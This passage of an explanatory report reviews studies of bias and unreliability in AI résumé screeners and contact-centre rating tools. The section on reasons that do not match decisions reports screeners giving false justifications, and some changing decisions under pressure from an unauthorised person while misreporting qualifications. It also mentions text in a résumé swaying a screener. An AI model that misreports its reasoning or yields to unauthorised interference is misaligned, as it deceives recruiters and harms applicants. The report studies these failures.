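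*Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022) reports a much larger test, with more than 83,000 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 of the biggest US companies. The companies contacted 24% of the applicants within 30 days. A distinctively Black name lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points, for an impact ratio of about 0.92. The gap is far smaller than in the 2004 study, perhaps because very large employers discriminate less than others. A graduation year that implied an age over 40 lowered the chance of contact by 0.6 points.

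Men and women did equally well on average, but only because some companies favoured men and others favoured women. Racial discrimination was also uneven, with the worst fifth of companies accounting for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Kline and colleagues found that discrimination varied little with which outside firm ran a company's hiring website, so screening software probably wasn't the reason the companies differed.

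### Race and gender in AI screeners

Some of the best-known evidence against AI screeners comes from embedding models, an older type of system that represents a résumé and a job description as lists of numbers and scores how similar they are. Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three of these models in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*. They put different names on 554 publicly available résumés, compared them with 571 job descriptions, and selected the 10% of résumés most similar to each description. Testing each model on nine occupations gave 27 tests for race and 27 for gender.

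White names had a significant advantage in 85.1% of the tests and Black names in 8.6%. Men's names had an advantage in 51.9% and women's in 11.1%. White men's names did better than Black men's names in every test. The percentages measure how often a gap appeared, not how large it was.

The result for race depended on which names the researchers used. In the main test, the white names were about 5.5 times as common as the Black names in a large collection of text, to match the relative sizes of the two populations. When Wilson and Caliskan switched to white names that were about as common as the Black ones, the pattern reversed, with Black names ahead in 51.9% of tests and white names in 22.2%. The disadvantage for Black names in the main test could still affect real applicants, because their names do differ in how common they are. But the models may have been responding at least partly to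 how common a name was, rather than to the race it suggested.

Chat models, which read an application and write an answer, show a different pattern. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), Gao, Jiang and Yan adapted the experiment by Kline and colleagues to 14 such models. They took about 6,000 real postings for entry-level jobs and invented four pairs of candidates for each. The two candidates in a pair were identical except that one had a Black-sounding name and the other a white-sounding name. Each model assessed 24,024 of these pairs, answering "yes" or "no" to whether each candidate should get a phone interview. For 13 of the models, the researchers also compared 48,048 pairs of men and women.

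The only model from 2023, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, advanced white names 2.12 percentage points more often than Black names. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear gap. Two of the nine results are not significant after correcting for the number of models tested. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models tested for gender favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points. The table shows selected results, with flip rates calculated from the published counts.

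| Model | Released | Group favoured by race (points) | Group favoured by gender (points) | Flip rate when race changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | White, 2.12 | Men, 1.92 | 5.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | No clear gap | Women, 5.80 | 9.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | Black, 0.61 | Women, 1.85 | 3.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | Black, 3.01 | Women, 0.84 | 15.2% |
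| GPT-oss-120b | August 2025 | No clear gap | Women, 0.68 | 11.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | Black, 1.04 | Women, 2.12 | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | No clear gap | No clear gap | 7.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | Black, 1.60 | Women, 0.67 | 5.9% |

Most of these gaps are small under the four-fifths rule. GPT-3.5-turbo advanced 91% of all candidates, so its racial impact ratio was about 0.98. The difference looks larger in rejection rates, which were roughly 10% for Black names and 8% for white names. Claude 3 Haiku is an exception on gender. It advanced only a quarter of the candidates, about 28% of the women and 22% of the men, for an impact ratio of 0.79, just below the rule's threshold of 0.8.

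A model's answers can also depend on candidates' names when there is no average gap between groups. GPT-oss-120b gave different answers for the Black and white candidates in 11.7% of pairs, but almost as many of those differences favoured white candidates as Black ones. An applicant can therefore lose an interview because of their name even when their group is not disadvantaged on average.

The change since 2023 is less convincing because Gao and colleagues tested only one model from that year. The task was also simpler than real screening, because the models saw the employer, job title, location and date of each posting but no list of requirements. Results from fuller applications point in the same direction, though. *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2025) changed the names and pronouns in application materials and found that the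 models slightly favoured women and non-white candidates. The researchers tested 11 models, according to Knowledge at Wharton, and the differences were often only a few percentage points. The pattern held when they changed the instructions, described the employer's school district as mostly white, or left out the interview transcripts.

### Black men and Black women

An average score for Black applicants can hide a difference between Black men and Black women. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2024) generated about 361,000 résumés for 20 entry-level jobs, with randomly chosen names, work histories, education and skills. GPT-3.5 scored each résumé from 0 to 100. Black candidates scored on average only 0.07 points below white candidates, a difference that could be due to chance. But compared with white men, Black men scored 0.30 points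 lower, white women 0.22 points higher and Black women 0.38 points higher.

Fractions of a point matter when many candidates are close to the cut-off. If an employer advanced everyone with a score of at least 80, about 35% of candidates would go forward. Compared with a similar white man, a Black man would be 1.4 percentage points less likely to advance, a white woman 1.4 points more likely, and a Black woman 1.7 points more likely.

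The researchers later extended the test to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3-70b. All five models gave women higher scores, and most gave Black men lower scores than white men, according to VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025). Black men also did worst in the embedding models that Wilson and Caliskan tested. Gao and colleagues combined men and women when they reported racial gaps, so Black women may account for much of the advantage they found for Black names. An employer that checks race and gender separately could likewise miss a bias against Black men.

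### Why the studies disagree

The type of model matters. An embedding model includes the name in the text it compares, so even a meaningless feature such as the name's rarity can change the score. A chat model, after learning to predict text, has usually also had post-training, which trains it to follow instructions and behave as its developer wants. Developers often use post-training to discourage discriminatory answers.

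The date of the model explains at most part of the disagreement between studies, because tests of GPT-3.5 alone also disagree. It favoured men in the test by Gao and colleagues and women in the test by An and colleagues. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two earlier résumé audits that also disagreed, although both tested the same version of ChatGPT 3.5. One found extensive racial and gender bias. The other found neither, but did find discrimination based on pregnancy and political affiliation.

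The two GPT-3.5 studies may have reached opposite results because they set different tasks. In one, the model answered yes or no and accepted 91% of candidates, so names could matter only for the few it was likely to reject. In the other, it gave each candidate a score, which can also reveal small differences among strong and average candidates. The instructions and résumés differed too, and no experiment has shown which of these differences reversed the result.

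The same model can favor women on one question about a résumé and men on another. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) asked models from the Llama 2, Mistral, Gemini and GPT families how qualified each applicant was, whether to hire them, and how much to pay them. Across the models, women were 14% more likely to be hired than otherwise identical men, and their qualifications were generally rated higher. Yet most of the models recommended lower pay for women. The gap was under three cents on the dollar across all industries combined, but reached 11 cents for one model in consulting. The models are old and the data come from a 2024 thesis, but the results show why testing only hiring decisions can't rule out bias in a system that also suggests salaries.

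The amount of information in a résumé also affects how much bias a test finds. *JobFair* (2024), a framework for testing gender bias in hiring, distinguishes statistical bias, which shrinks when the model is given more information about the applicant, from taste-based bias, which does not. A test using résumés that contain little information will pick up both. When Wilson and Caliskan cut the résumés down to a name and a job title, the share of gender tests with a significant gap rose from 63% to 85%, and all of the increase came from tests that favoured women.

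Some studies report selection rates for real applicants instead of the effect of changing a name. Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, gave nine general-purpose models about 10,000 real applications with the names and other personal details removed. The lowest impact ratio between racial groups ranged from 0.64 to 0.81, depending on the model. These ratios look much worse than the results of the paired tests, but real groups may differ in their qualifications, and the measure compares the group selected least often with the one selected most often, out of seven. GPT-4o's ratio of 0.77 came from comparing Native American with Asian candidates, while it selected Black candidates 96% as often as white ones.

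The paired tests give reasonable evidence that current chat models no longer usually show a simple preference for white or male names. They don't show that AI screeners in general favour women and Black applicants, because employers use many kinds of system, and Black men can lose out even where Black applicants do well on average.

### Age and disability

Researchers have studied age much less than race and gender, but the best recent evidence shows a more consistent bias by age. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) tested ten open models from ten developers, all released in 2025 or later. To check whether a bias was already present before post-training, they compared each base model, which has mainly learned to predict text, with the version its developer released after post-training.

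One experiment used realistic but artificial data for 76 occupations that usually require a bachelor's degree. Each model received a job vacancy and two candidates, and had to choose one to interview. The researchers kept one candidate fixed and gave the other eight identities by combining Black or white names, male or female names, and graduation dates that implied an age under 35 or over 45. They ran each comparison 20 times and switched the order of the candidates in half of the runs, because models often react to order. Each version of each model made 121,600 decisions.

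On average, the base models chose older candidates about two percentage points less often than younger ones. Post-training widened this gap by 3.6 points, to nearly six. The gap grew in eight of the ten models. IBM's Granite 4 had no age gap before post-training and a ten-point gap afterwards. In the released versions, the penalty for older candidates ranged from about 1 to 13 points.

The figure is much larger than the 0.6-point penalty that Kline and colleagues found among human recruiters, but the tests differ too much for a direct comparison. A forced choice between two similar people turns even a slight preference into a rejection, and Kline's study divided younger from older applicants at 40 instead of leaving out ages close to the cutoff. It is also unclear whether the models were reacting to age itself. The profiles gave a current job title but no career history, so a model might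 treat a 55-year-old with the same title as a 30-year-old as someone whose career had stalled. That would still disadvantage people because of their age, but an employer would need a different remedy.

Post-training also made the models better at choosing candidates who fit the job. How well each candidate's skills, degree and previous title matched the vacancy explained 9.3% of the variation in the models' choices before post-training and 16.5% after it. An employer who looked only at the quality of the selected candidates would see an improvement.

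There is far less evidence on disability. Wilson and Caliskan cite a 2024 test by Glazko and colleagues in which ChatGPT ranked résumés that mentioned disability in connection with an award highest in only 25% of cases. This suggests that an achievement can count against someone if it reveals a disability. But the test covered an older chatbot and one way of disclosing disability, so it is weak evidence of how often current screeners reject disabled applicants.

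### When many employers share a bias

An applicant rejected by one employer that discriminates can still get a job elsewhere, but may have nowhere to go when every employer's screener makes the same mistake, even if each screener is no more biased than the recruiters it replaced.

Suppose a qualified person applies for ten similar jobs and has a 40% chance of rejection at each. If the employers decide independently, the chance that all ten reject her is 0.4¹⁰, or about one in 10,000. If one employer is prejudiced and always rejects her, the chance rises only to about one in 3,800. But if all ten use the same screener and it gives the same answer each time, the chance is 40%. Each employer's rejection rate is the same whether the ten decide independently or share a screener, so an audit of a single employer could not distinguish the two cases.

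When companies use the same model, biases that had offset one another across companies can add up. In the experiment by Kline and colleagues, some companies favoured men and others favoured women. If those companies all adopted one model that favoured women, men would be at a disadvantage at every company.

Bone and colleagues call the shared biases of different models "monocultural", by analogy with a field of nearly identical plants that one disease can destroy. They counted a candidate as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose the candidate in fewer than half of the runs. Post-training raised the share of excluded candidates from 5.6% to 17.3%. The share would have been about 1% if the models had chosen independently and favoured each candidate half the time, and close to 50% if they had all agreed.

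Most of the increase came from agreement about qualifications. The researchers split the correlation between models' choices into a part due to candidates' identities and a part due to everything else. The average correlation between two models rose by 0.09 for identity and by 0.38 for everything else. Employers would want much of this agreement, because accurate screeners should agree about which candidate is weaker. But it hurts candidates just below the cut-off, who can no longer count on recruiters having different preferences.

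Exclusion rates differed mainly by age. After post-training, 20.1% of older candidates and 14.5% of younger ones were systemically excluded. Across the eight combinations of race, gender and age, the rates ranged from 12.2% to 21.7%, compared with 2.9% to 8.3% for the base models. The gap between the highest and lowest rates grew from 5.4 to 9.5 percentage points, but it shrank in relative terms, with the highest rate going from almost three times the lowest to less than twice. It is debatable which comparison matters more, but the absolute difference better shows how many additional people are affected.

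All ten models judged each candidate for the same vacancy against the same rival. Someone who applies to ten companies faces different requirements and competitors, so the 17.3% doesn't estimate how many job seekers would be rejected everywhere. The level also depends heavily on the task. In a second version, the models rated one applicant at a time from 1 to 10, and group exclusion rates went from under 1% for the base models to between 47% and 55% after post-training. The rates rose after post-training in both versions, and older people were at a disadvantage in both.

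These results can occur even when employers buy different products. The ten models came from companies including Google, IBM, Alibaba and Mistral, yet their choices became more similar after post-training. Bone and colleagues suggest that shared public datasets may contribute, and that firms could reduce the problem by creating their own datasets. They also want regulators to measure how closely different employers' biases match, since no employer can see this from its own records.

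### How bias enters a screener

The human writing used to train language models contains stereotypes about who does which job, and models can pick these up. The experiment by Bone and colleagues supports this explanation because several base models were biased before post-training. The base version of Google's Gemma 3, for example, chose Black candidates about seven percentage points less often than white ones. The experiment does not show which texts caused the bias. Wilson and Caliskan come closer to isolating a feature of the text, since they reversed the racial pattern by changing only how common the names were. However, they had to estimate how common the names were from other text because the developer of the underlying model had not released its training data.

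The before-and-after comparison across ten models is direct evidence that post-training worsens age bias. The researchers also had intermediate versions of one model, Olmo, from the Allen Institute for AI. Its age penalty rose from 5.1 to 10.1 points after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from examples of good answers. Later stages, which trained it on preferences between answers and on tasks with checkable results, changed the penalty very little. Supervised fine-tuning also brought the largest improvement in matching candidates to jobs. It's unclear which examples produced the age bias, and one model is too few to establish a general pattern.

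Researchers have mostly inferred the role of post-training in race and gender bias. Gao and colleagues think that developers' efforts to remove bias pushed later models past neutrality, and Gaebler and colleagues suggest a similar explanation. Neither study compared models before and after post-training. Bone and colleagues did, and found only limited support for this explanation. Post-training moved choices toward Black candidates by 1.5 points on average and toward women by 1.1 points. But almost all of the shift on race came from two models that started with a strong bias against Black candidates, and one model accounted for about half of the shift on gender.

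Seven of the ten base models already favoured women and five favoured Black candidates, so overcorrection in post-training can't explain those preferences. The newer training text may include answers written by earlier chatbots, which would pass on some of their tendencies, but none of these experiments tests that.

**Past hiring data.** Amazon's résumé-ranking tool is the standard example of a screener that learned bias from past hiring decisions. It learned to mark down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club", and the company scrapped it. The account is plausible, but it comes from press reports about one system rather than an experiment. Training on past decisions does not always lead to unequal selection. Anzenberg and colleagues, who work for the hiring-software company Eightfold, report that the company's model, which learned from hiring data, had a lowest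 racial impact ratio of 0.96, well above those of the general-purpose models. Eightfold was testing a product it sells and used past hiring outcomes to judge accuracy, so independent tests would be more persuasive. An employer that uses a general chat model can avoid this source of bias by not giving the model past decisions to learn from.

A proxy is a detail that reveals or stands in for a protected trait. Graduation year is the clearest example, since Bone and colleagues made a candidate look older by changing only that. Names are also proxies, but they can suggest social class as well as race. To reduce that problem, the researchers used about 500 full names for each combination of race and gender.

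The address on a résumé can also affect how it is screened. Bertrand and Mullainathan assigned addresses at random and found that human recruiters called applicants back more often when the address was in a wealthier, better-educated or whiter neighbourhood. The evidence for AI is weaker. In the test by An and colleagues, GPT-3.5 favoured women more strongly, and apparently penalised Black men less, when the résumé came from California or New York than when it came from Florida, Georgia or Texas. The researchers consider this only suggestive because they had just five states.

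Gendered wording is harder to remove from a résumé than a name or an address. Wilson and Caliskan describe research by Parasurama and Sedoc in which women more often used words like "cared" and "volunteered", while men more often used "repaired" and "competed". These differences correlated with hiring outcomes, but the words may not have caused those outcomes, since word choice may also reflect different experience. *Gender differences in resume language and gender gaps in salary expectations* cites evidence that women who used less feminine language in cover letters were less likely to be hired for male-dominated jobs, which suggests that advising women to write more like men could backfire.

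## Wrong and unstable judgments of qualifications

A screener can treat every group alike and still judge qualifications badly. It may choose the weaker of two candidates, overlook a missing requirement, or advance a résumé once and reject the same one later. Comparing selection rates won't reveal these errors if they affect all groups equally, so researchers test for them separately.

### Recognising the stronger candidate

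Castleman and colleagues used their constructed résumés to test validity in two ways. Some pairs had one clearly stronger candidate, and others had equal qualifications but different wording and different signs of race or gender. This gave them two measures:

criterion validity = unequal pairs in which the screener picks the stronger candidate ÷ all unequal pairs

discriminant validity = equal pairs in which the screener declines to choose ÷ all equal pairs

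A useful screener needs both. One that never chose anybody would have perfect discriminant validity and a criterion validity of zero.

The résumés in each unequal pair differed by one, two or three qualifications, taken from real job descriptions, mostly in technology. Two language models wrote the résumés, in case a screener favoured one model's style, and nine models judged them. The table covers seven of the nine and gives a range where results differed depending on which model wrote the résumés.

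| Model | Picked the stronger, one qualification apart | Picked the stronger, three apart | Declined to choose between equals (software jobs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 98% | 99% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 66–73% | 91–95% | 90% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 73–81% | 18% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50–59% | 86–97% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% | 96% |

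On the closest pairs, Llama 3.3 70B picked the stronger candidate no more often than a coin toss would, mainly because it often chose neither. For eight of the nine models, at least 84% of errors were abstentions. Claude Sonnet 4 picked the weaker candidate in well under 1% of pairs.

If a recruiter then reads both résumés, an abstention only adds time. But many hiring systems have to produce a ranking, so something other than qualifications will decide the close cases. The smaller models also had the opposite problem of choosing between equally qualified candidates, which Llama 3.1 8B did in 82% of the software pairs. Some models described two candidates as equal in their explanations but still chose one for "better formatting", although the formats were similar. Castleman and colleagues suspect that training pushes models to give a definite answer.

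Some of the recorded errors are debatable. One job posting called for a technical degree "or equivalent practical experience". One candidate had a computer science degree and the other listed no education. Seven of eight models chose neither, which the test counted as wrong, but a recruiter might well have made the same judgment. Models also did worse when the extra qualification appeared only in the résumé's opening summary, where it was nearly always a soft skill such as curiosity.

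Other results suggest that the table overstates how well the models judge qualifications. When the researchers started from real résumés posted on Reddit, criterion validity fell by nine percentage points on average. Rewording the instructions made little difference to most models, but Gemma 3 12B's score fell from 96% to 69%.

All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably do better on such clear-cut pairs. The evidence on newer models comes from a messier test. Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, used 1,759 pairings of a résumé with a job description, each already labelled "fit" or "not fit". OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna answered questions about the applicant's skills, experience and education, and a formula turned the answers into a score from 0 to 100. A randomly chosen "fit" pairing scored higher than a randomly chosen "not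 fit" pairing 64% of the time with Sol and 65% with Luna, where guessing would give 50%. With a cut-off tuned on separate data, Sol rejected 54% of the pairings labelled "fit".

The labels may be much of the reason these figures look alarming beside the 2025 results. They grouped "potential" fits with good ones. A far cheaper model scored 63%, almost the same as Sol, and one would expect several systems to level off at a similar score if the labels were unreliable. Unless experts check the labels, the test can't show how many qualified people Sol would reject.

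### Asking for a score or a yes

An employer can get a better or worse judgment from the same model by changing the form of answer it asks for. Roy and colleagues wrote a résumé with only the required qualifications for each of 14 jobs in India, then made 14 edited versions of each by removing up to three requirements or adding up to three preferred qualifications. Four open models judged each of the 210 résumés 20 times. Fifteen experts who compared a sample of the pairs of résumés agreed with the intended order in about 80% of their judgments.

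The next table shows the number of jobs, out of 14, where a model's average judgment fell, as it should, when the résumé met one or three fewer requirements.

| Model | One removed: pass/fail | One removed: grade 1–5 | One removed: score 0–100 | Three removed: pass/fail | Three removed: grade 1–5 | Three removed: score 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 1 | 9 | 12 | 5 | 10 | 13 |
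| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7 | 13 | 11 | 12 | 14 | 14 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 0 | 6 | 11 | 2 | 10 | 14 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10 | 11 | 14 | 11 | 13 | 14 |

For every model, scores followed qualifications better than pass/fail answers did. For a backend engineering job, the average score MiniMax-M3 gave a résumé dropped from 72 to 59.5 when the résumé no longer included evidence of database work, automated testing and program interfaces. But when asked for a yes or no, the model shortlisted both versions every time.

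The comparison slightly favors scores because it counts any fall, however small. A score that varied only at random would fall in about half the jobs, so 11 out of 14 is weaker evidence than it looks. Some individual effects were also in the wrong direction. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score for a mid-level backend engineer rose by an estimated two points when evidence of automated testing, which the job required, was removed from the résumé.

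The right cut-off score depends on the model. Roy and colleagues looked for the cut-off that best reproduced each model's own pass/fail decisions, and found values from 53 to 73. An applicant who scored 60 would be above the cut-off for MiniMax-M3 and well below it for GPT-OSS-120B. An employer that changes models but keeps its old cut-off may therefore change its hiring standard by accident.

Checklists, which give a separate finding for each qualification, can still miss that a candidate lacks a required one. All four models reliably detected when a preferred qualification had been added, but they detected the removal of a required one much less reliably, at rates from 26% for MiniMax-M3 to 87% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A recruiter who trusts these checklists would advance some people who lack what the job requires.

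### The order of candidates

Employers can avoid cut-offs by asking a model to compare candidates directly, but then the order of the résumés can affect the result. In an experiment by Roy and colleagues, all four models chose the stronger of two candidates more often when that person's résumé came second. Nemotron-3-Ultra did so 58% more often and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 45% more often. When the stronger résumé came first, these two models chose it less than half the time. With four candidates, the strongest was most likely to be chosen when listed last, and less likely the nearer their résumé was to the top.

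Other models favor candidates listed first, so placing the best candidates last would not be a safe remedy. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) had five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, rank sets of four applications. Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places on average, or about one place in every nine rankings. This effect was small but at least as large as any racial gap in the same rankings.

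In the same study, the models rated all four applications as tied every time when they were identical apart from a name, a hobby or a neighbourhood, and the instructions allowed ties. This is an easier test than the one by Castleman and colleagues, who reworded one résumé in each equal pair. Two real applicants never submit the same text, so the models' failures on the reworded résumés are probably a better guide to how they would judge equally qualified applicants in practice.

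The simplest remedy is to repeat the comparison with the candidates in a different random order each time and combine the results. *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which this substantially improved rankings without changing the model. The employer pays for every extra run, however. Another option is to score each résumé separately, which removes order effects but brings back the problem of setting a cut-off.

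### Wording and layout

People with the same experience describe it differently, and software that extracts text from a file can scramble what they wrote. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, invented 102 candidates for 17 occupations and produced each résumé in five forms: bullet points, a wordier version, paragraphs, AI-polished prose, and text with errors typical of file conversion. A program discarded versions that changed the facts. Models then scored each résumé separately, and the researchers checked whether any two candidates stayed in the same order when both résumés switched from bullet points to another form.

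Depending on the model, between 28.5% and 45.6% of these comparisons changed. Llama 3.1 8B ranked the stronger candidate higher most often, in 78% of pairs, but still changed its ranking in almost 30% of the comparisons. In a breakdown for one model, damaged layout caused the most changes, followed by AI polish.

Not every change was a mistake, because one pair in five consisted of equally qualified candidates and some changes corrected an earlier error. The models were also small and dated from 2023 and 2024, so large current models may well be more consistent. The employer's formatting also mattered. Llama 3.1 8B recognised the stronger candidate in only 62% of pairs when the request was not in the chat format meant for that model. Applicants would have no way to know about such a setting, and an employer might never check it.

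A model may also favour résumés that read like its own writing. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, had several models produce their own versions of 2,245 résumés that people had written before generative AI became common. Most of the models preferred their own version to the human one, even after the researchers controlled for quality. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own résumés.

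The models' preference for their own writing was largest in business jobs such as sales and accounting. Telling the screener to ignore who wrote the résumé, or combining its vote with those of smaller models, reduced this preference by 17% to 63%. Most of the models tested were from 2024, and it is unclear how strongly current ones favour their own writing. An ordinary bias audit would miss this preference unless one group of applicants used the favoured tool more than another.

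### Different answers to the same résumé

A language model's output is usually partly random, so the same application can get a different result on a second run. Ul Haq and colleagues measured this with 572 real résumés for 11 jobs, with 41 to 65 applicants each. They scored every résumé seven times with identical instructions, averaged the scores, and took the top five for each job as the reference shortlist. In a typical run, GPT-6.1 Sol's top five was missing 18% of those people, or about one per job, and GPT-6 Luna's was missing 30%, or one or two per job.

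The scores changed little. Sol's typically varied by about 1.4 points out of 100, and with a pass mark of 50, fewer than 2% of its pass/fail results changed. But when dozens of applicants compete for five places, many have nearly the same score, so a point or two decides who gets in. Ties at the cut-off also made the shortlists less stable. An employer that checked only whether pass/fail results were repeatable would greatly overestimate how stable the shortlists are.

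The employer can't switch the randomness off when the two OpenAI models use step-by-step reasoning, because they then accept only the default setting. Ul Haq and colleagues also tested two "decision models", which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers and write no text. One of them, JEV, changed only 3% of shortlist places. The other, Laya, gave exactly the same result every time, but its scores were barely better than guessing at separating "fit" from "not fit". They also found that adding a single line with a name or a demographic label to the top of a résumé pushed between 12% and 24% of Laya's shortlisted candidates out of the top five.

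Some randomness is defensible when candidates are equally good. If the fifth and sixth candidates are tied, a lottery between them is fair, and it keeps the sixth from losing to the same rival at every company. But the recruiter doesn't know the choice was random, because the list shows different scores and perhaps a paragraph on why one candidate is better. Averaging several runs would make the scores more stable, and a person could review candidates who remain very close.

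### Reasons that do not match decisions

The "better formatting" explanations show that a screener's stated reasons, which recruiters will often check first, can be false in ordinary use. Roy and colleagues found a more systematic problem when someone without the necessary permission tried to change a decision. In 2,191 tests, that person wanted the opposite of the screener's original decision. The screener changed its decision in 93 of these tests, and a new fault appeared in its justification all 93 times. When it kept its decision, a new fault appeared in only eight of 2,098 tests.

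In some cases the screener began to report a missing qualification as present, an error a reviewer could find only by opening the résumé. In others it still reported the evidence correctly but made a decision that contradicted it. Text in a résumé can also sway a screener, and separating that text from the screener's instructions reduces the effect.

These tests all involved attempted interference, so they don't give a rate for everyday screening. The low figure for unchanged decisions is reassuring, but Roy and colleagues checked only whether the stated reasons agreed with the résumé and the rules. A model could pass that check even if it had reached its decision in some other way.

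### One call or two agents

The studies so far tested models that judge a résumé in a single step. An agent-based system could gather and question the evidence first, which might make it more careful. Gao and Jiang (2026), in *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated*, compared the two approaches on 600 résumé-job pairs, constructing a strong, a borderline and a weak résumé for each of 200 real job postings.

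In the one-call version, a model received the job posting and the résumé and gave two scores, one from the employer's point of view and one from the candidate's. The applicant passed if the scores averaged at least 0.75. In the other version, one agent had only the job posting and a second had only the résumé. The first asked about the requirements, the second answered from the résumé, and both updated their scores until a fixed set of rules produced a decision. Applicants who listed fewer than 10% of the required skills failed before the conversation began. Borderline cases that reached the conversation took about nine model calls per decision.

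With GPT-5.5, the pass rate rose from 33.3% with one call to 39.3% with two agents. With Claude Opus 4.7, it rose only from 34.0% to 35.5%, a net gain of nine applications, but 39 decisions changed. The two agents passed 24 applications that the single call had rejected and rejected 15 that it had passed, ten of which were strong. Using two agents therefore did more than make the screening more lenient.

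A pass rate measures how many applicants advance, but not which ones. Suppose two screeners each advance 50 of 200 applicants. Both have a pass rate of 25%, but their lists could share all 50 names or none. One way to measure the overlap is to divide the number of people on both lists by the number on at least one. If the result is 0.4, the lists share about 29 names, and each has about 21 that the other lacks. Switching screeners would then change the outcome for about 42 people without changing the pass rate.

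This is close to what Gao and Jiang found. They ran both procedures three times on 191 borderline applications, and lowered the cut-off for the single call until it passed about as many as the two agents did. The overlap between the procedures was only 0.35 to 0.43. Random variation between runs explains part of the disagreement, but two runs of the same procedure always overlapped more, from 0.57 to 0.87. No other cut-off on the single call's score came close to reproducing the list of people the two agents passed in all three runs.

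Gao and Jiang ran the applications that had passed all three runs three more times. The two agents again passed 34 of the 36 applications that both procedures had selected, but of the 20 that only the two agents had consistently selected, 11 passed all three new runs. The single call showed no such drop. It again passed 29 of the 36 shared selections and 31 of the 35 that only it had selected.

The two agents' overall rate of repetition was 80%, compared with 85% for the single call, and the drop was clear only for GPT-5.5, so the results don't show that two agents are generally less reliable. Many of the 20 were probably borderline cases that had been lucky the first time. An applicant with an 80% chance of passing each run will pass three in a row about half the time, so three passes are weak evidence of a stable judgment. The extra people an employer finds with a new procedure may be the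 ones with the least certain results.

Gao and Jiang do not say which procedure is better, and their experiment couldn't show which is. The procedures differed in the number of calls, the decision rules and the early skills check as well as in the use of two agents, so any of these could have caused the differences in their results.

### What constructed résumés cannot show

These tests can show that a screener overlooks a qualification, but not whether people with that qualification do the job better, because nobody hired the constructed candidates.

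Real applicants are also harder to judge, since some exaggerate and some leave out details that would help them. Castleman and colleagues describe their test as necessary but not sufficient. A screener that fails it has a clear defect, but one that passes may still misjudge subtler differences. When a language model writes the résumés, its style may affect the results too. In Gao and Jiang's experiment, GPT-5.5 wrote the résumés and was also one of the two models that judged them.

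Evidence about job performance has to come from people who were hired. The retention figures in Jabarian and Henkel's experiment with AI interviews provide some. Résumé screening produces no such evidence about the people it rejects, but vendors could at least test whether hired applicants with higher scores do better work. Few have published such tests. Castleman and colleagues cite a 2020 investigation that looked at 18 companies selling algorithmic pre-employment assessments and found published validation studies from only one.

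## Bias and error in rating employees and serving customers

Employers can check a hiring decision against the person's later job performance, but AI systems now help rate that performance too. Biased or inaccurate ratings mislead an employer about both its staff and the screening system that selected them. In customer service, a single system may answer thousands of people a day, and the company often learns of a wrong answer only when someone complains.

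### Ratings of contact-centre staff

Companies that serve customers by phone usually score a sample of calls against a list of questions, such as whether the employee greeted the customer or solved the problem. Human reviewers typically cover less than 5% of calls (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2026, *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*). A language model can score every call and write coaching notes for each employee. The scores can affect pay and promotion.

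Mayilvaghanan and colleagues at Observe.AI, a contact-centre software company, tested 18 models on 3,000 transcripts of real calls from 12 industries. The models answered yes-or-no questions that contact centres use to assess staff. They also gave scores from 0 to 100 for their confidence in each answer, the employee's strengths and the employee's need for improvement.

The researchers then changed one of 13 traits that should not affect the answer. Four concerned the employee's identity: gender, ethnicity, religion and disability. They changed gender by swapping names and pronouns, and suggested a disability by adding, for example, a comment about a slow screen reader. Five concerned circumstances outside the call, which they described in a note above the transcript, such as whether the employee was a trainee with two weeks' service or a senior adviser with seven years'. The last four concerned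 style, such as politeness and formality.

The main result for each trait is its flip rate, which the researchers calculate as follows:

flip rate = (1 / (|P| × N)) × Σᵢ Σ 1[Yᵢ(c) ≠ Yᵢ(c′)]

N is the number of transcripts, and P is the set of pairs of versions to compare. Yᵢ(c) is the model's answer for transcript i when the trait has the value c. The expression in square brackets is 1 if the two answers differ and 0 if they match, and the formula adds these up over every pair and every transcript.

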